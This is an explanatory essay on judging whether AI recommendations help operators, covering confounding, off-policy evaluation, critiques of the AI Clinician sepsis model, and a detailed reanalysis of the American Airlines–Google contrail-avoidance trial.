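A plant could test the adjustment with a recommendation that works something like a placebo. For example, engineers often alternate identical pumps to even out wear, and switching from one to the other should have almost no effect on energy use. If hours in which operators adopt the recommendation to switch still use less energy after adjustment, the adjustment is inadequate. Murray, Claggett and colleagues (2020) ran this kind of test on the placebo group of a heart-failure trial before estimating the drug's effect. They found no clear association between taking the placebo and death, but the confidence interval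 for the hazard ratio ran from 0.51 to 2.52, so the test could have missed a substantial bias. A plant with thousands of hours of data could run a much more precise test.

### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

No test can rule out every unrecorded confounder, so the analyst should use a *sensitivity analysis* to state how strong one would have to be to explain the result. In the simplest version, the confounder changes the outcome by the same amount whether or not the operator follows the recommendation, and is unrelated to the recorded conditions. The bias is then the confounder's effect on the outcome multiplied by the difference in its frequency between adopted and rejected cases.

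If a plant's adjusted saving is 4 units per hour, a hidden condition that is 20 percentage points more common in rejected hours would have to add 20 units to hourly energy use to explain the whole saving. Engineers can judge whether such a condition is plausible. In the example plant, it would have to raise energy use as much as a full disturbance without appearing in the log.

Suppose a hidden factor in the TREWS study was as unevenly distributed between the two groups as blood culture orders, which differed by 18.7 percentage points. To explain the whole 2.73-point difference in mortality, the factor would have to raise the risk of death by 14.6 points, a large effect when about 18 percent of the comparison group died. To bring the lower end of the confidence interval to zero, it would have to raise the risk by only 5.7 points. A hidden confounder is therefore unlikely to account for the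 entire difference, but a fairly ordinary one could make the evidence for any benefit inconclusive.

The apparent gains from counterintuitive recommendations are usually the least robust in this analysis. If operators follow these recommendations only when extra staff are in the control room, as at Bagdad, the share of cases with extra staff differs by close to 100 percentage points between followed and rejected recommendations. An apparent gain of 10 units could then disappear if the extra staff alone improved results by slightly more than 10 units.

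## Can logs show what rejected recommendations would have done?

Even a perfect adjustment can only show how advice worked in conditions where operators sometimes took it. A manager who wants to let the AI act without operator approval needs to know what the whole strategy would do, including the recommendations that operators refused. *Off-policy evaluation* is a method for estimating this from a log of other people's decisions (a "policy" is a rule that picks an action in each situation). It can work well for a strategy that resembles usual practice but works worst for counterintuitive advice.

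### Reweighting past decisions

The standard method, *importance weighting*, extends the weighting from the previous section to sequences of decisions, such as ten hours at a plant or a patient's stay in intensive care. Let $\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)$ be the probability that operators choose action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$, and let $\pi_e(a_t\mid s_t)$ be the probability that the AI would choose it. Sequence $n$ then gets the weight

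$$w_n=\prod_{t}\frac{\pi_e(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

and the estimated value of the AI's strategy over $N$ sequences with outcomes $R_n$ is

$$\hat V=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} w_n R_n$$

If the AI recommends a single setting at each step, the numerator is 1 when the operators chose that setting and 0 otherwise. One departure therefore gives the whole sequence a weight of 0, and the sequences in which the operators always chose the recommended setting must represent all the others.

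With enough data, this gives the right answer under two conditions. The log must contain everything that influenced both the decisions and the outcome, as with any adjustment. There must also be *overlap*, which means that in each kind of situation, operators sometimes took every action the AI would take there. The invented cooling plant from the first section lacks overlap because its operators never accept advice during chiller restarts. Weighting can't correct for this, because the log contains no restart hours in which operators followed the advice. An unweighted average of the hours that matched the advice would cover only cool weather.

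### How quickly the evidence runs out

If operators match the AI in half of their decisions, independently at each step, only one ten-step sequence in $2^{10}=1{,}024$ matches throughout. A log of 1,024 sequences would contain about one usable sequence, with a weight of 1,024.

Matching sequences are much rarer for counterintuitive advice. In the earlier example with 1,000 recommendations, operators adopted 5 percent of the counterintuitive ones. If a strategy needs two such steps in a row, about one sequence in 400 will match it, and if it needs three, about one in 8,000. The matching sequences will probably also come from unusual occasions, as at Bagdad.

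Analysts measure the loss with the *effective sample size*, roughly the number of equally weighted cases that would give an equally precise estimate:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_n w_n\right)^2}{\sum_n w_n^2}$$

If 100 sequences have equal weights, the effective sample size is 100. If one has a weight of 100 and the other 99 each have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is 3.9, because that one sequence dominates the average.

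The effective sample size shrinks just as badly in real medical logs. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) evaluated AI strategies for preventing blood clots after a stroke, using the records of 44,894 Korean patients. There were only two decisions per patient and six possible treatments, yet the effective sample size was 93.6, or 0.21 percent of the patients. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026), the effective sample size was 1.9 out of 500.

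This analysis may be easier for plants than for hospitals. If a setting affects energy use only in the same hour, the analyst can evaluate each hour separately and needs the operator's choice to match the AI's recommendation only in that hour. If the effects last three hours and operators match the AI half the time, one three-hour sequence in eight will be usable. But measuring damage that builds up over months, like compressor wear, would require months of matching decisions.

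The effective sample size also shrinks more slowly with sequence length if the new strategy departs only slightly from usual practice. Suppose operators match the AI in half of their decisions and want to know what would happen if they matched it in 60 percent. Each step then multiplies the weight by 1.2 or 0.8, and 1,024 ten-step sequences have an effective sample size of about 690. The same log that is nearly useless for judging closed-loop operation could be quite useful for judging slightly higher adoption.

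### The AI Clinician

Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, the sepsis dosing system mentioned earlier, in *Nature Medicine* in 2018. They sorted patients' records into 750 states and treatments into 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). For each four-hour period, they estimated how likely a patient in one state was to move to another after each treatment. They used these probabilities to compute which treatments had the best predicted survival.

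Their off-policy estimates rated the AI's strategy above the doctors'. They also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had given the doses the AI would have recommended. This second result is weaker evidence for the AI than it appears, because the doctors had never seen its advice. Whether their doses matched it depended on how they chose to treat each patient, and so on how ill the patient was.

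Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) showed in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* that such a pattern proves little. The team, which included three of the AI Clinician's authors, trained a similar system on records of 19,275 sepsis patients and plotted mortality against the gap between the recommended dose and the dose given. Mortality was lowest where the gap was zero. They then drew the same plot for a strategy that picks doses at random and for one that never treats anyone. Both curves resembled the first, and for vasopressors all three were indistinguishable.

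Suppose mildly ill patients receive no vasopressors and 5 percent of them die, while severely ill patients receive large doses and 30 percent die. The never-treat strategy matches the care of the mildly ill patients, so mortality is 5 percent where doctors agreed with it and 30 percent where they didn't. The learned strategy gave a similar curve largely because of how the researchers grouped the doses. Most patients who received vasopressors got small amounts and a few got very large ones, so three of the four non-zero dose levels were close to zero on the plot's scale.

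Importance weighting is a more principled test, but too few patients matched the learned strategy to give a precise estimate. Of 3,855 patients in the test data, an average of only 25 had received exactly the treatments that the strategy recommended. By the formula above, the effective sample size is even smaller unless all 25 have equal weights. Even with equal weights, the margin of error on a mortality rate of 21 percent, the average in these data, would be about 16 percentage points. The matching patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour periods compared with 13 for all patients. Even a strategy of always giving the doctors' most common treatment for each state, the closest a fixed rule can get to usual practice, matched only 167 patients.

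With so few matches, weighting can reintroduce selection bias. In one weighted estimate, never treating anyone ranked above every other strategy, including the doctors' own. That estimate included only patients who had received neither fluid nor vasopressors, and they were at lower risk to begin with.

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed to the same warning sign in the original paper. Komorowski and colleagues had repeated their procedure 500 times, and in most of the repetitions a strategy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors. If a scoring method ranks leaving septic patients untreated above treating them, a high score by that method is weak evidence that the AI's strategy is good.

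Two of these critics, Nemati and Shashikumar, later took part in the TREWS dispute. They and their colleagues rebuilt the system using data from 5,366 patients who had received both fluid and vasopressors. They show one patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for much of a 15-hour stretch while the rebuilt AI recommended no treatment. This is only one case, and the original system might have behaved differently because it used four-hour periods instead of one-hour ones.

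Their more general objection is that importance weighting leaves hard cases out of the AI's score. When a very sick patient dies despite good care, the death counts against the doctors, but it drops out of the AI's score if the AI would have done something else. Similar patients who did receive the AI's recommended treatment are supposed to stand in for the ones who drop out. The method becomes seriously flawed when hardly any equally sick patients received that treatment, and the count of 25 suggests that this was a real problem with sepsis records.

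A separate error occurs when the recorded situation already includes the effect of the action. Jeter and colleagues explain that a patient's blood pressure can plunge, a doctor can give a vasopressor, and the pressure can recover, all within four hours. The record for that period may then show normal pressure and a vasopressor, and an AI could learn that patients with normal pressure should get the drug. Matching hours on the temperature after the operator changed the setting is the same mistake.

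This problem extends beyond one system because the AI Clinician made four-hour periods standard in later work, according to *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025). *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* found that forcing irregular decisions into a fixed schedule can produce strategies that perform poorly on any other schedule. The usual tests can't detect this because they use data divided in the same way. A plant that logs hourly averages could make both mistakes, so it should record the conditions at the moment each recommendation appears.

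Hospital records also omit some of the reasons for treatment decisions. Doctors often withdraw vasopressors because a dying patient has moved to comfort care, and *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) notes that the historical data have no label for this. In the log, stopping the drug can look like the cause of death. A plant log could mislead in the same way if operators cut the feed to a unit because they knew it was about to fail.

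The AI Clinician's doses may be better than usual care, and none of this shows that they would harm patients, but the records can't show whether they are better. Few researchers have tested such systems on people. Of 50 healthcare studies counted in the work on temporal resampling, 45 were purely retrospective and three included prospective human trials.

### What the log shows without any assumptions

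An analyst who doesn't trust the weights can ask how good or bad the missing outcomes could possibly be. Suppose operators adopt 20 percent of recommendations, and 90 percent of the adopted cases succeed. These successes make up 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 of all cases. Carrying out the other 80 percent of recommendations might have failed every time or succeeded every time, so the success rate under full adoption is somewhere between 0.18 and 0.98. In general, if $p$ is the adoption rate and $s$ is the success rate among adopted cases, the success rate $\theta$ under full adoption satisfies

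$$ps \;\le\; \theta \;\le\; ps+(1-p)$$

These are called *worst-case bounds*. A longer log doesn't narrow the gap between them, because the gap equals the share of recommendations that operators reject.

The comparison between full adoption and usual practice is even less certain, because nobody knows how the adopted cases would have gone without the advice. If 70 percent of the rejected cases succeeded, usual practice would succeed in between 56 and 76 percent of all cases. Full adoption could be anything from 58 percentage points worse than usual practice to 42 points better. When each outcome is either a success or a failure, this range is always 100 points wide and always includes zero, whatever the adoption rate. Without further assumptions, a log can't show whether full adoption would be better or worse than usual practice.

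Assumptions can narrow the range, but they need justification. If operators are at least as good as chance at picking sound advice, the rejected recommendations would have succeeded no more often than the adopted ones, and the upper bound falls from 0.98 to 0.90. If engineers could guarantee that at least half of the rejected recommendations would succeed, the lower bound would rise to 0.58. Both assumptions might be reasonable for ordinary advice. But when the advice is counterintuitive, the assumption about operators is circular, because the manager is trying to find out whether they judge such advice well. The study of bail judges could narrow a similarly wide range only because the court had assigned cases roughly at random.

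### Simulating the rejected advice

The remaining option is to build a model of the plant and use it to predict what would have happened. The model always produces a prediction, even for actions nobody has ever taken, which makes this approach tempting and rather dangerous.

A model fitted to usual practice learns how the plant responds to the settings operators normally choose. For other settings it extrapolates, and its errors can be large in either direction. An AI that searches for the best predicted result will tend to choose settings whose results the model overestimates. Suppose it compares 20 unfamiliar settings, none of them better than usual practice, and the model's prediction for each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 units. The best-looking setting will appear to save about 19 units on average. Pei and colleagues write that maximisation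 favours the treatments that the records cannot verify.

Gottesman and colleagues saw this happen with sepsis. Their learned strategies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the data linked aggressive treatment with death and contained almost no evidence about minimal treatment. The counterintuitive recommendation came from this gap, but the log alone would give no way to distinguish it from a real discovery.

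The model's estimate of the learned strategy's value was also implausibly high. On the researchers' scale, the doctors' care was worth about 30, and a strategy under which no patient died would be worth about 50. The model's estimate was around 70, which would require every patient to survive and leave intensive care in less than half the usual time. Methods that combine a model with importance weights give less noisy estimates than weights alone, but in the same study they retained some of the model's upward bias.

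The failure in Rhee's stroke study is less obvious. Because the effective sample was so small, Rhee relied instead on a model that predicts each patient's eventual score under a given strategy. The score was based mainly on disability after three months. The AI seemed to beat the doctors by 0.0101 points (p = 0.0002). Rhee then used a separate model to predict each patient's results from their condition on admission. When Rhee subtracted these predictions from the results, the advantage fell to 0.0025 points (p = 0.29).

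In theory, that subtraction shouldn't affect the comparison, because both strategies start with the same patients and subtracting a prediction based only on admission data lowers both scores equally. The revised score also left out separate terms for death and near-complete recovery, which could explain part of the change. Still, a large drop suggests that the original model's estimate of the treatment effect included some of the difference between sicker and healthier patients.

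*Advisor mode*, the industrial replay test from the first section, also uses a model to evaluate the advice. At each step of a recorded tobacco batch, the controller's own model predicts the temperature and moisture its recommended settings would have produced. In *Online Learning Control Strategies for Industrial Processes*, the predicted results for 16 batches stayed closer to their targets than the actual results did.

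Returning to the recorded state at each step keeps prediction errors from accumulating, but it also hides delayed effects. Tobacco takes five to eight minutes to pass through the drum, and the test doesn't simulate the effects of a recommendation for that long. The test also uses the same model to choose the settings and to evaluate them, as with the Schneider Electric copper assistant.

The comparison also favours the controller because real measurements include random disturbances, while a model usually predicts something close to the average. The test used a standard quality index that divides the distance to the nearest specification limit by three times the standard deviation. If half of the variance in moisture were unpredictable, replacing real readings with predictions would raise the index by about 40 percent even if the advice did nothing. A fairer test would compare the model's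 predictions for the recommended settings with its predictions for the settings operators actually chose.

Developers can make model-based estimates more trustworthy by keeping the AI close to usual practice. In the tobacco test, most recommendations had to stay within about 10 percent of the operators' settings. In Pei and colleagues' system, a language model trained to imitate doctors proposes a few treatments, and a second model picks the one with the best estimated outcome. Limiting the number of proposals keeps the system closer to what doctors do. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) treats distance from past practice as an indicator of how much of a strategy remains untested.

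Like Suncor's advisory software, such a system will rarely propose anything surprising. In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) accept this limitation and conclude that records are better suited to refining existing treatments than to discovering new ones.

There is more reason to trust a simulator's predictions for unfamiliar settings if it is built from physical laws, such as the conservation of energy, than if it is fitted only to logs. Either kind can be wrong, so engineers can test it on the rare occasions when operators tried something unusual, by leaving those occasions out of the fitting data and checking whether the simulator predicts what happened. At the Bagdad mill, for example, they could fit a simulator to data from before 19 October 2018, which doesn't include the faster feed rate, and compare its predictions for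 a shrinking stockpile with what happened over the following weeks.

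## What is learned by randomising which cases receive advice?

When logs aren't enough to settle a question, a trial can randomise which cases receive advice and leave operators free to refuse it. American Airlines and Google ran such a trial in 2025 to test whether AI-designed flight plans reduce contrails. Dispatchers turned down about 85 percent of the plans. Contrails fell by 12 percent or 62 percent, depending on which flights one counts.

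### The 2025 contrail trial

Contrails are the white streaks that form behind aircraft when ice crystals grow on engine soot in cold, humid air. Some last for hours and trap heat, particularly at night. WTOP News' *American Airlines and Google say AI helped airplanes reduce contrails that trap* (2026) cites an estimate by Contrails.org, a research group that took part in the trial, that contrails account for 1 to 2 percent of global warming. A plane can avoid many contrails by flying slightly higher or lower.

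*Efficacy of Scalable Airline-led Contrail Avoidance* (Sankar, Dean and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that could offer such plans across a whole airline. A model trained on satellite images forecasts where contrails will form. The airline's planning software, Flightkeys, then searches for the cheapest plan, pricing forecast warming at $50 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent. It leaves some contrails if avoiding them would burn too much fuel.

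The advice went to flight dispatchers, who plan each flight and share legal responsibility for it with the captain. In an earlier trial in Maastricht's airspace, air traffic controllers made the altitude changes. Dispatchers saw the contrail plan next to one or more ordinary plans, and a coloured border marked the flight. In *The Flight Dispatcher role*, Pechman, who manages international dispatch at American Airlines, explains that the airline asked dispatchers to judge the contrail plan on the usual factors, such as weather, fuel and arrival time, and not on its climate impact. Taking part was voluntary for dispatchers and pilots. For at least the first two weeks, they used their own judgement about how much extra fuel was too much.

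Every two to three weeks, the researchers randomly assigned each route to treatment or control. The trial covered 28 routes from the United States to Europe, and most of the flights were overnight. A flight counted only if the forecast warming from its ordinary plan was at least 10 tonnes. On control routes, dispatchers and pilots received no indication that a flight was in the trial. After the trial ended in May 2025, an algorithm matched contrails in satellite images to individual flights. The main outcome was the length of observed contrail divided by the distance flown within the satellite's view.

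The control group had 1,172 flights and the treatment group had 1,232. Dispatchers released the contrail plan to the crew for 190 of the treatment flights, or 15.4 percent, and crews flew 112 of those as planned. The paper's text gives the share of treatment flights flown as planned as 7.8 percent, but 112 out of 1,232 is 9.1 percent. The airline had hoped for 200 avoidance flights.

In interviews afterwards, dispatchers gave several reasons for refusing contrail plans. Some plans had the aircraft descend and climb again mid-flight, a safe manoeuvre that dispatchers and crews preferred to avoid. The airline likes its flights to follow the organised tracks across the North Atlantic, and the software features that make this easy didn't work for contrail plans. The screen showed contrail regions only from above, so it was hard to see why a plan changed altitude. Dispatchers also accepted fewer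 plans when they were busy, and sometimes rejected the contrail plan because of turbulence. Acceptance varied widely between dispatchers and between routes.

Some of these reasons have little to do with how many contrails a flight would produce, but others might be related to it. For example, storms make dispatchers busy, and stormy air may be more or less likely than calm air to produce contrails. The flights with released plans are therefore not a random sample of the flights that received a plan.

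### 12 percent or 62 percent?

| Flights | Number | Contrail rate | Reduction compared with control flights (95% interval) | Forecast reduction compared with the same flights' ordinary plans (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 1,172 | 5.9% | – | – |
| All treatment flights | 1,232 | 5.3% | 11.6% (2.1 to 20.3) | – |
| Contrail plan released | 190 | 3.8% | 29.5% (9.7 to 46.0) | 25.0% (11.5 to 36.8) |
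| Contrail plan flown as planned | 112 | 2.1% | 62.0% (47.1 to 75.3) | 49.2% (34.9 to 60.9) |

The reductions compared with control flights adjust for aircraft type, so they differ a little from what the rates alone would give.

An *intention-to-treat comparison* includes every case assigned to receive advice and every case assigned not to, whatever the operators did. Here it gives 11.6 percent. Refusals lower this number but belong in it, because an airline that installed the same system with the same rules would get refusals too. The comparison estimates the effect of offering the advice and is much less informative about the effect of flying a contrail plan.

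A *per-protocol comparison* keeps only the cases in which the advice was followed as planned, which gives 62.0 percent. This undoes the randomisation, because dispatchers, crews and weather all affected which 112 flights were kept. The control group still contains every kind of flight, including those whose dispatchers would have refused a contrail plan. Analysts cannot identify and remove those flights, because their dispatchers were never offered a plan.

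The 29.5 percent for released plans has the same problem, and the 62.0 percent for flown plans also involves selection on something close to the outcome. The researchers counted a plan as flown if the forecast warming along the actual path was within a small margin of the forecast warming along the planned one, so a flight that strayed into air where the model predicted contrails would usually be excluded. Judging from the published totals, the 78 flights excluded at this stage averaged about 277 km of observed contrail, compared with 255 km for the average control flight. Excluding them makes sense for estimating what happens when a plane actually avoids that air. But if crews abandoned plans mainly where contrail regions were large or hard to get around, the remaining flights are those for which avoidance was easier.

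Sankar and colleagues were aware of this problem and checked for it using ordinary plans that Flightkeys had also produced for these flights but nobody flew. For each flight, they compared the contrail length forecast along the cheapest ordinary plan with the length forecast along the path actually flown. The reduction was 25.0 percent for released plans and 49.2 percent for plans flown. Because each flight is compared with itself, differences in route, weather and dispatcher mostly cancel out.

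Both figures are lower than the observed reductions, though the intervals overlap a good deal. The 62.0 and 49.2 percent reductions have different baselines, so the gap between them can understate the selection bias. If the flights that flew the contrail plans had a contrail rate of 2.1 percent, and this was 49.2 percent lower than under their ordinary plans, then the ordinary plans would have given a rate of 2.1 ÷ 0.508, or about 4.1 percent. The control group's rate was 5.9 percent. So these flights would have been 1.8 points below the control group even with ordinary plans, and flying the contrail plans lowered the rate by another 2.0 points. On this rough arithmetic, which mixes forecasts with observations, nearly half of the apparent effect is selection bias. The intervals are wide enough that the true share could be much smaller.

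In the open review of *Efficacy of Scalable Airline-led Contrail Avoidance* (2026), a referee objected that overlapping intervals don't show causation. The researchers replied that they were only looking for consistent evidence, and adjusted their wording. They also argued that any confounding was very small compared with the observed differences. That claim seems too confident given the 4.1 percent.

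The check could also make the plans look better than they were, because the researchers scored them with the same forecast that Flightkeys had used to design them. The copper and tobacco tests raise the same concern. But forecast and observed contrail rates agreed on average in each group, which makes a large error of this kind less likely.

There is better evidence that avoidance works when crews carry it out. *Feasibility test of per-flight contrail avoidance in commercial aviation* reports an earlier trial that randomised individual flights. Participating pilots adjusted their altitude on the flights assigned to avoidance, and that group had 63.6 percent fewer contrails than the control group. Dispatchers' choices can't have inflated this figure, because it compares whole randomised groups. But the participating pilots were following a special procedure, which is very different from the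 routine operations that the 2025 trial was meant to test.

### How the 62 percent travelled

Google's *Our new study explores how AI can reduce the climate impact of* (2026) mentions the trial's 2,400 flights and correctly gives the 62 percent reduction for flights that "successfully flew" the contrail plans, but it omits the 11.6 percent figure and the fact that only 112 flights flew the plans. PYMNTS's *Google and American Airlines Use AI to Reduce Contrails 62%* then describes a 62 percent reduction across a trial of 2,400 flights, although about half of those flights were controls and the reduction among the rest was less than a fifth as large. WTOP News and R&D World both report the 62 percent as the result for the 112 flights.

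The fuel finding needs similar care. Flights that flew the contrail plan used 0.02 percent more fuel than control flights, with an interval from −1.17 to 1.16 percent. Ritchie, in *Technology can cut plane contrails by two-thirds*, suspects that dispatchers may have accepted the plans that needed only small diversions. This is quite plausible because the airline had invited dispatchers to reject plans that burned too much fuel. The refused plans could have used more fuel.

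Google's next trial provides even less basis for comparison. Armada and Vogler (2026) report in *Our new contrail avoidance trial in Asia-Pacific* that Cathay Pacific targeted more than 100 flights, that more than 80 of them followed contrail-avoidance routes, and that this reduced their contrail warming by roughly 40 percent. Adoption was much higher than at American Airlines, so selection may matter less, but the announcement doesn't mention a control group or explain how the flights that followed these routes compare with similar flights that received no advice.

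### The complier effect

It is reasonable to want to know what each released plan achieved, and randomisation can provide an answer without comparing accepted advice with refused advice. Suppose that some flights have a dispatcher who would release the contrail plan if offered it. Statisticians call such cases *compliers*. Random assignment puts about the same share of compliers in both groups, although nobody can pick them out of the control group. If an offer makes no difference to the other flights, the entire difference between the groups must come from the compliers. With an adoption rate of $p$,

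$$\text{intention-to-treat difference} = p\times\text{complier effect}+(1-p)\times 0$$

and therefore

$$\text{complier effect}=\frac{\text{intention-to-treat difference}}{p}$$

At the hypothetical cooling plant from the first section, offering advice saves an average of 4 kWh per hour, and operators adopt it in 40 percent of hours. Dividing 4 by 0.4 gives 10 kWh, the true hourly saving in the hours when they adopt it.

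The calculation's most important assumption is that an offer changes nothing unless the operator adopts it. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* calls this *exclusion* and notes that it fails when a recommendation changes how people carry out a decision, or when their effort or timing matters and the data don't record it. For example, an operator might reject a recommended pump speed but check the pump more closely because of it. If this saved 1 kWh in each of the cooling plant's rejected hours, the offer would save 4.6 kWh per hour on average. The formula would attribute all of that saving to the adopted hours, giving 11.5 kWh per adopted hour instead of 10. Partial adoption causes the same error if the analyst counts it as refusal.

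The formula must also change if operators sometimes choose the recommended action without advice. If they use the recommended setting in 70 percent of hours with an offer and 30 percent without one, the analyst should divide by the difference, 0.4. In that case, the analyst must also assume that nobody avoids a setting because the AI recommended it, though a resentful crew might. The contrail trial avoided this complication because control dispatchers had no contrail plan to release.

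Finally, advice in one case mustn't affect the outcome of another. Google's operators broke this rule when they learned to spread the cooling load, and dispatchers could break it if time spent on contrail plans left them less time for other flights.

### What did each released plan achieve?

Sankar and colleagues don't report a complier effect, but their unadjusted rates allow a rough estimate. The contrail rate was 5.9 percent in the control group and 5.3 percent in the treatment group. Dividing the 0.6-point difference by 0.154 gives a fall of about 4 points per released plan. Using the reported 11.6 percent reduction, which is 0.68 points before rounding, gives 4.4 points. Flights with released plans had a contrail rate of 3.8 percent, so these estimates imply a rate of about 8 percent had they flown ordinary plans. Releasing the contrail plan would therefore have prevented about half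 of their contrails.

This is a rough calculation with a very wide margin of error. Dividing the ends of the intention-to-treat interval by the adoption rate gives a range of 0.8 to 7.7 points per released plan.

The implied baseline of 8 percent is also suspicious, because it would mean that dispatchers released contrail plans mainly for flights that would otherwise have produced far more contrails than average. The check against unflown plans suggests a baseline of about 5.1 percent (3.8 ÷ 0.75), slightly below the control group's rate.

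Oddly, the treatment flights whose dispatchers refused the advice also left less contrail than the control group. Treatment flights without a released plan left an average of 239 km of observed contrail, compared with 255 km in the control group and 170 km for flights with a released plan. Together, the treatment flights left about 33,400 km less contrail than they would have at the control average. About 17,100 km of this difference, roughly half, comes from flights that never used the advice.

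One explanation is that exclusion failed because dispatchers may have noticed the coloured border and steered the ordinary plan away from contrails without releasing the contrail plan. But these flights' paths matched the cheapest ordinary plan well enough for the researchers to use that plan as their baseline, which is some evidence against this explanation.

Chance or an imbalance between the groups seems more likely. Boeing 777s made up 74 percent of control flights but only 50 percent of treatment flights. Adjusting for aircraft type leaves the 11.6 percent unchanged, so the planes are probably not responsible, but the gap shows how unevenly the random draw divided the routes, which differ in weather as well as aircraft. New York to London Heathrow stayed in the control group from the fifth week to the end, while Philadelphia to Zurich was in the treatment group for as long as it was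 in the trial.

Fuel use also suggests that the groups differed in ways other than the advice. After adjustment for aircraft type, the treatment group used 0.55 percent less fuel than the control group. Avoiding contrails should take slightly more fuel, and flights with released plans did use 0.30 percent more, so the saving must have come from flights that ignored the advice. Sankar and colleagues attribute it to leftover differences between the groups. A referee noted that these differences could also affect contrails. The researchers agreed and pointed to their check against unflown plans, but that check covers only flights with released plans and can't correct the 11.6 percent figure.

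If the check is right and released plans reduced contrails by 25 percent, offering advice would have reduced them by much less than 11.6 percent. A fall from 5.1 to 3.8 percent on 15.4 percent of the flights lowers the average rate by 0.2 percentage points, or about 3 percent of the control group's rate, which is just inside the trial's interval.

The interval is probably too narrow. The researchers calculated it as though each flight had been randomised separately, but whole routes were randomised for weeks at a time, and flights on the same route in the same fortnight meet similar weather. The published schedule lists at most 180 such assignments, with about 13 flights in each. If the correlation between flights in the same assignment were only 0.1, the interval should be about 50 percent wider and would include zero. So the trial is reasonable evidence that offering contrail plans helps,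 but it doesn't establish by how much.

Calculating the effect per plan flown, instead of per plan released, would give an even less plausible estimate. Dividing 0.68 points by 9.1 percent gives a fall of 7.5 points, which is more than the control group's entire rate. This calculation assumes that the 78 plans released but not flown as planned had no effect. But a crew that flies half of a contrail plan may well avoid some contrails, or run into new ones. It is safer to count a recommendation as adopted as soon as it could affect the outcome.

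### The cost of low adoption

Refusals reduce the difference that a trial is trying to detect without reducing the noise. If $\tau$ is the complier effect, the difference between the groups is only $p\tau$. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the outcome from one case to the next, a trial with an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent threshold needs about

$$n=\frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{(p\tau)^2}$$

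cases in each group. The required number therefore grows with $1/p^2$. With an adoption rate of 50 percent, the trial must be 4 times as large as with full adoption. At 15.4 percent, it must be 42 times as large.

The contrail trial's published intervals imply that $\sigma$ is about 7 points. Suppose a released plan lowers a flight's contrail rate by 3 points. If dispatchers released every plan, 85 flights in each group would be enough to detect the effect. If they released 15.4 percent of plans, the trial would need about 3,600 flights in each group, three times as many as it had. For the counterintuitive recommendations in the earlier example, which operators adopted 5 percent of the time, the required sample is 400 times what full adoption would need.

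Low adoption also magnifies bias. An accidental difference of 0.3 points between the groups' contrail rates would be hard to notice, but dividing it by 0.154 adds about 2 points to the complier effect. Adding more flights on the same few routes wouldn't necessarily remove the difference.

Dropping the refused cases to regain precision leaves only the 112 flights that dispatchers and crews selected. The result for these flights looks much stronger than the intention-to-treat result, with a p-value below 0.001 instead of 0.011, but a p-value accounts only for chance variation, not for this selection.

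A better approach is to exclude cases where adoption is unlikely, using only information available before random assignment and applying the same rule to both groups. If dispatchers never released contrail plans on half of the routes, dropping those routes would double the adoption rate, and the trial would need a quarter as many flights. The results would apply only to the remaining routes, but including the others would have added only noise to the estimate.

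Researchers can also try to raise adoption. Sankar and colleagues suggest showing dispatchers a vertical profile of the contrail regions and giving pilots contrail information in the cockpit. Fortune's *Google and the UK think changing flights paths could cut down on* (2026) describes a larger, 30-month trial in which hundreds of flights will change altitude by up to 2,000 feet. The trial should give a more precise answer if a comparable group of flights carries on as usual.

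### Advice that operators always refuse

The complier effect covers only the cases in which an offer changes what the operator does, so it leaves out the chiller restarts at the cooling plant. If carrying out the advice in those cases used 60 or 1,600 kWh per hour instead of 160, every average in the trial would be the same, however long the trial ran.

In the contrail trial, dispatchers refused the plans for 1,042 flights. Ritchie concludes that the technology works when people use it and that the main obstacle is human behaviour. That may be largely right, since a view missing from a dispatcher's screen doesn't affect whether a plan is good. But dispatchers also refused plans because of turbulence, and Sankar and colleagues mention that the software may have difficulty finding a flyable plan around a large contrail region. Ordering dispatchers to release every plan wouldn't necessarily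 halve the contrails on those flights, and it could burn more fuel or make the ride rougher for passengers.

Improving the software would also change which flights the complier effect describes. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* points out that people's responses can depend on the interface, how someone explains the system, and their experience with it. If dispatchers could see the vertical profile, they might accept plans with mid-flight climbs, and the average effect of released plans could then rise or fall even if the plans stayed the same.

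This limitation is severe for counterintuitive advice. In the earlier example, operators adopted five recommendations and refused 95. A large enough trial that randomised the offers would correctly estimate a complier effect of 10 units, whether the refused recommendations were valuable or harmful.

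## What is learned by assigning whole periods to the AI or to usual practice?

A trial that leaves operators free to refuse advice can't show what the refused advice would have done. Finding out requires following the advice without anyone deciding case by case whether to do so. At a plant, the simplest way is to draw up a schedule in advance that assigns each day or shift to either the AI or usual practice. During the AI's periods, the operators or the control system carry out every recommendation within the operating envelope, the range of settings that engineers allow for the trial.

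At the invented cooling plant from the first section, the AI's days would include the chiller restarts that use 160 kWh per hour when operators follow the advice. The AI's days and the usual-practice days would both average 114 kWh per hour. The manager would learn that following every recommendation saves no energy, which is impossible to learn from the plant's log or a trial of offers.

Statisticians call this design a *switchback experiment*. According to *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020), technology firms use it when they can't split what they are testing. A ride-hailing company that gave a new fare algorithm to half of a city's drivers would also change conditions for the other half, so it switches the whole city between the old and new algorithms. A cooling plant has the same problem because its chillers share pipes and pumps.

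### Two cooling plants on alternate days

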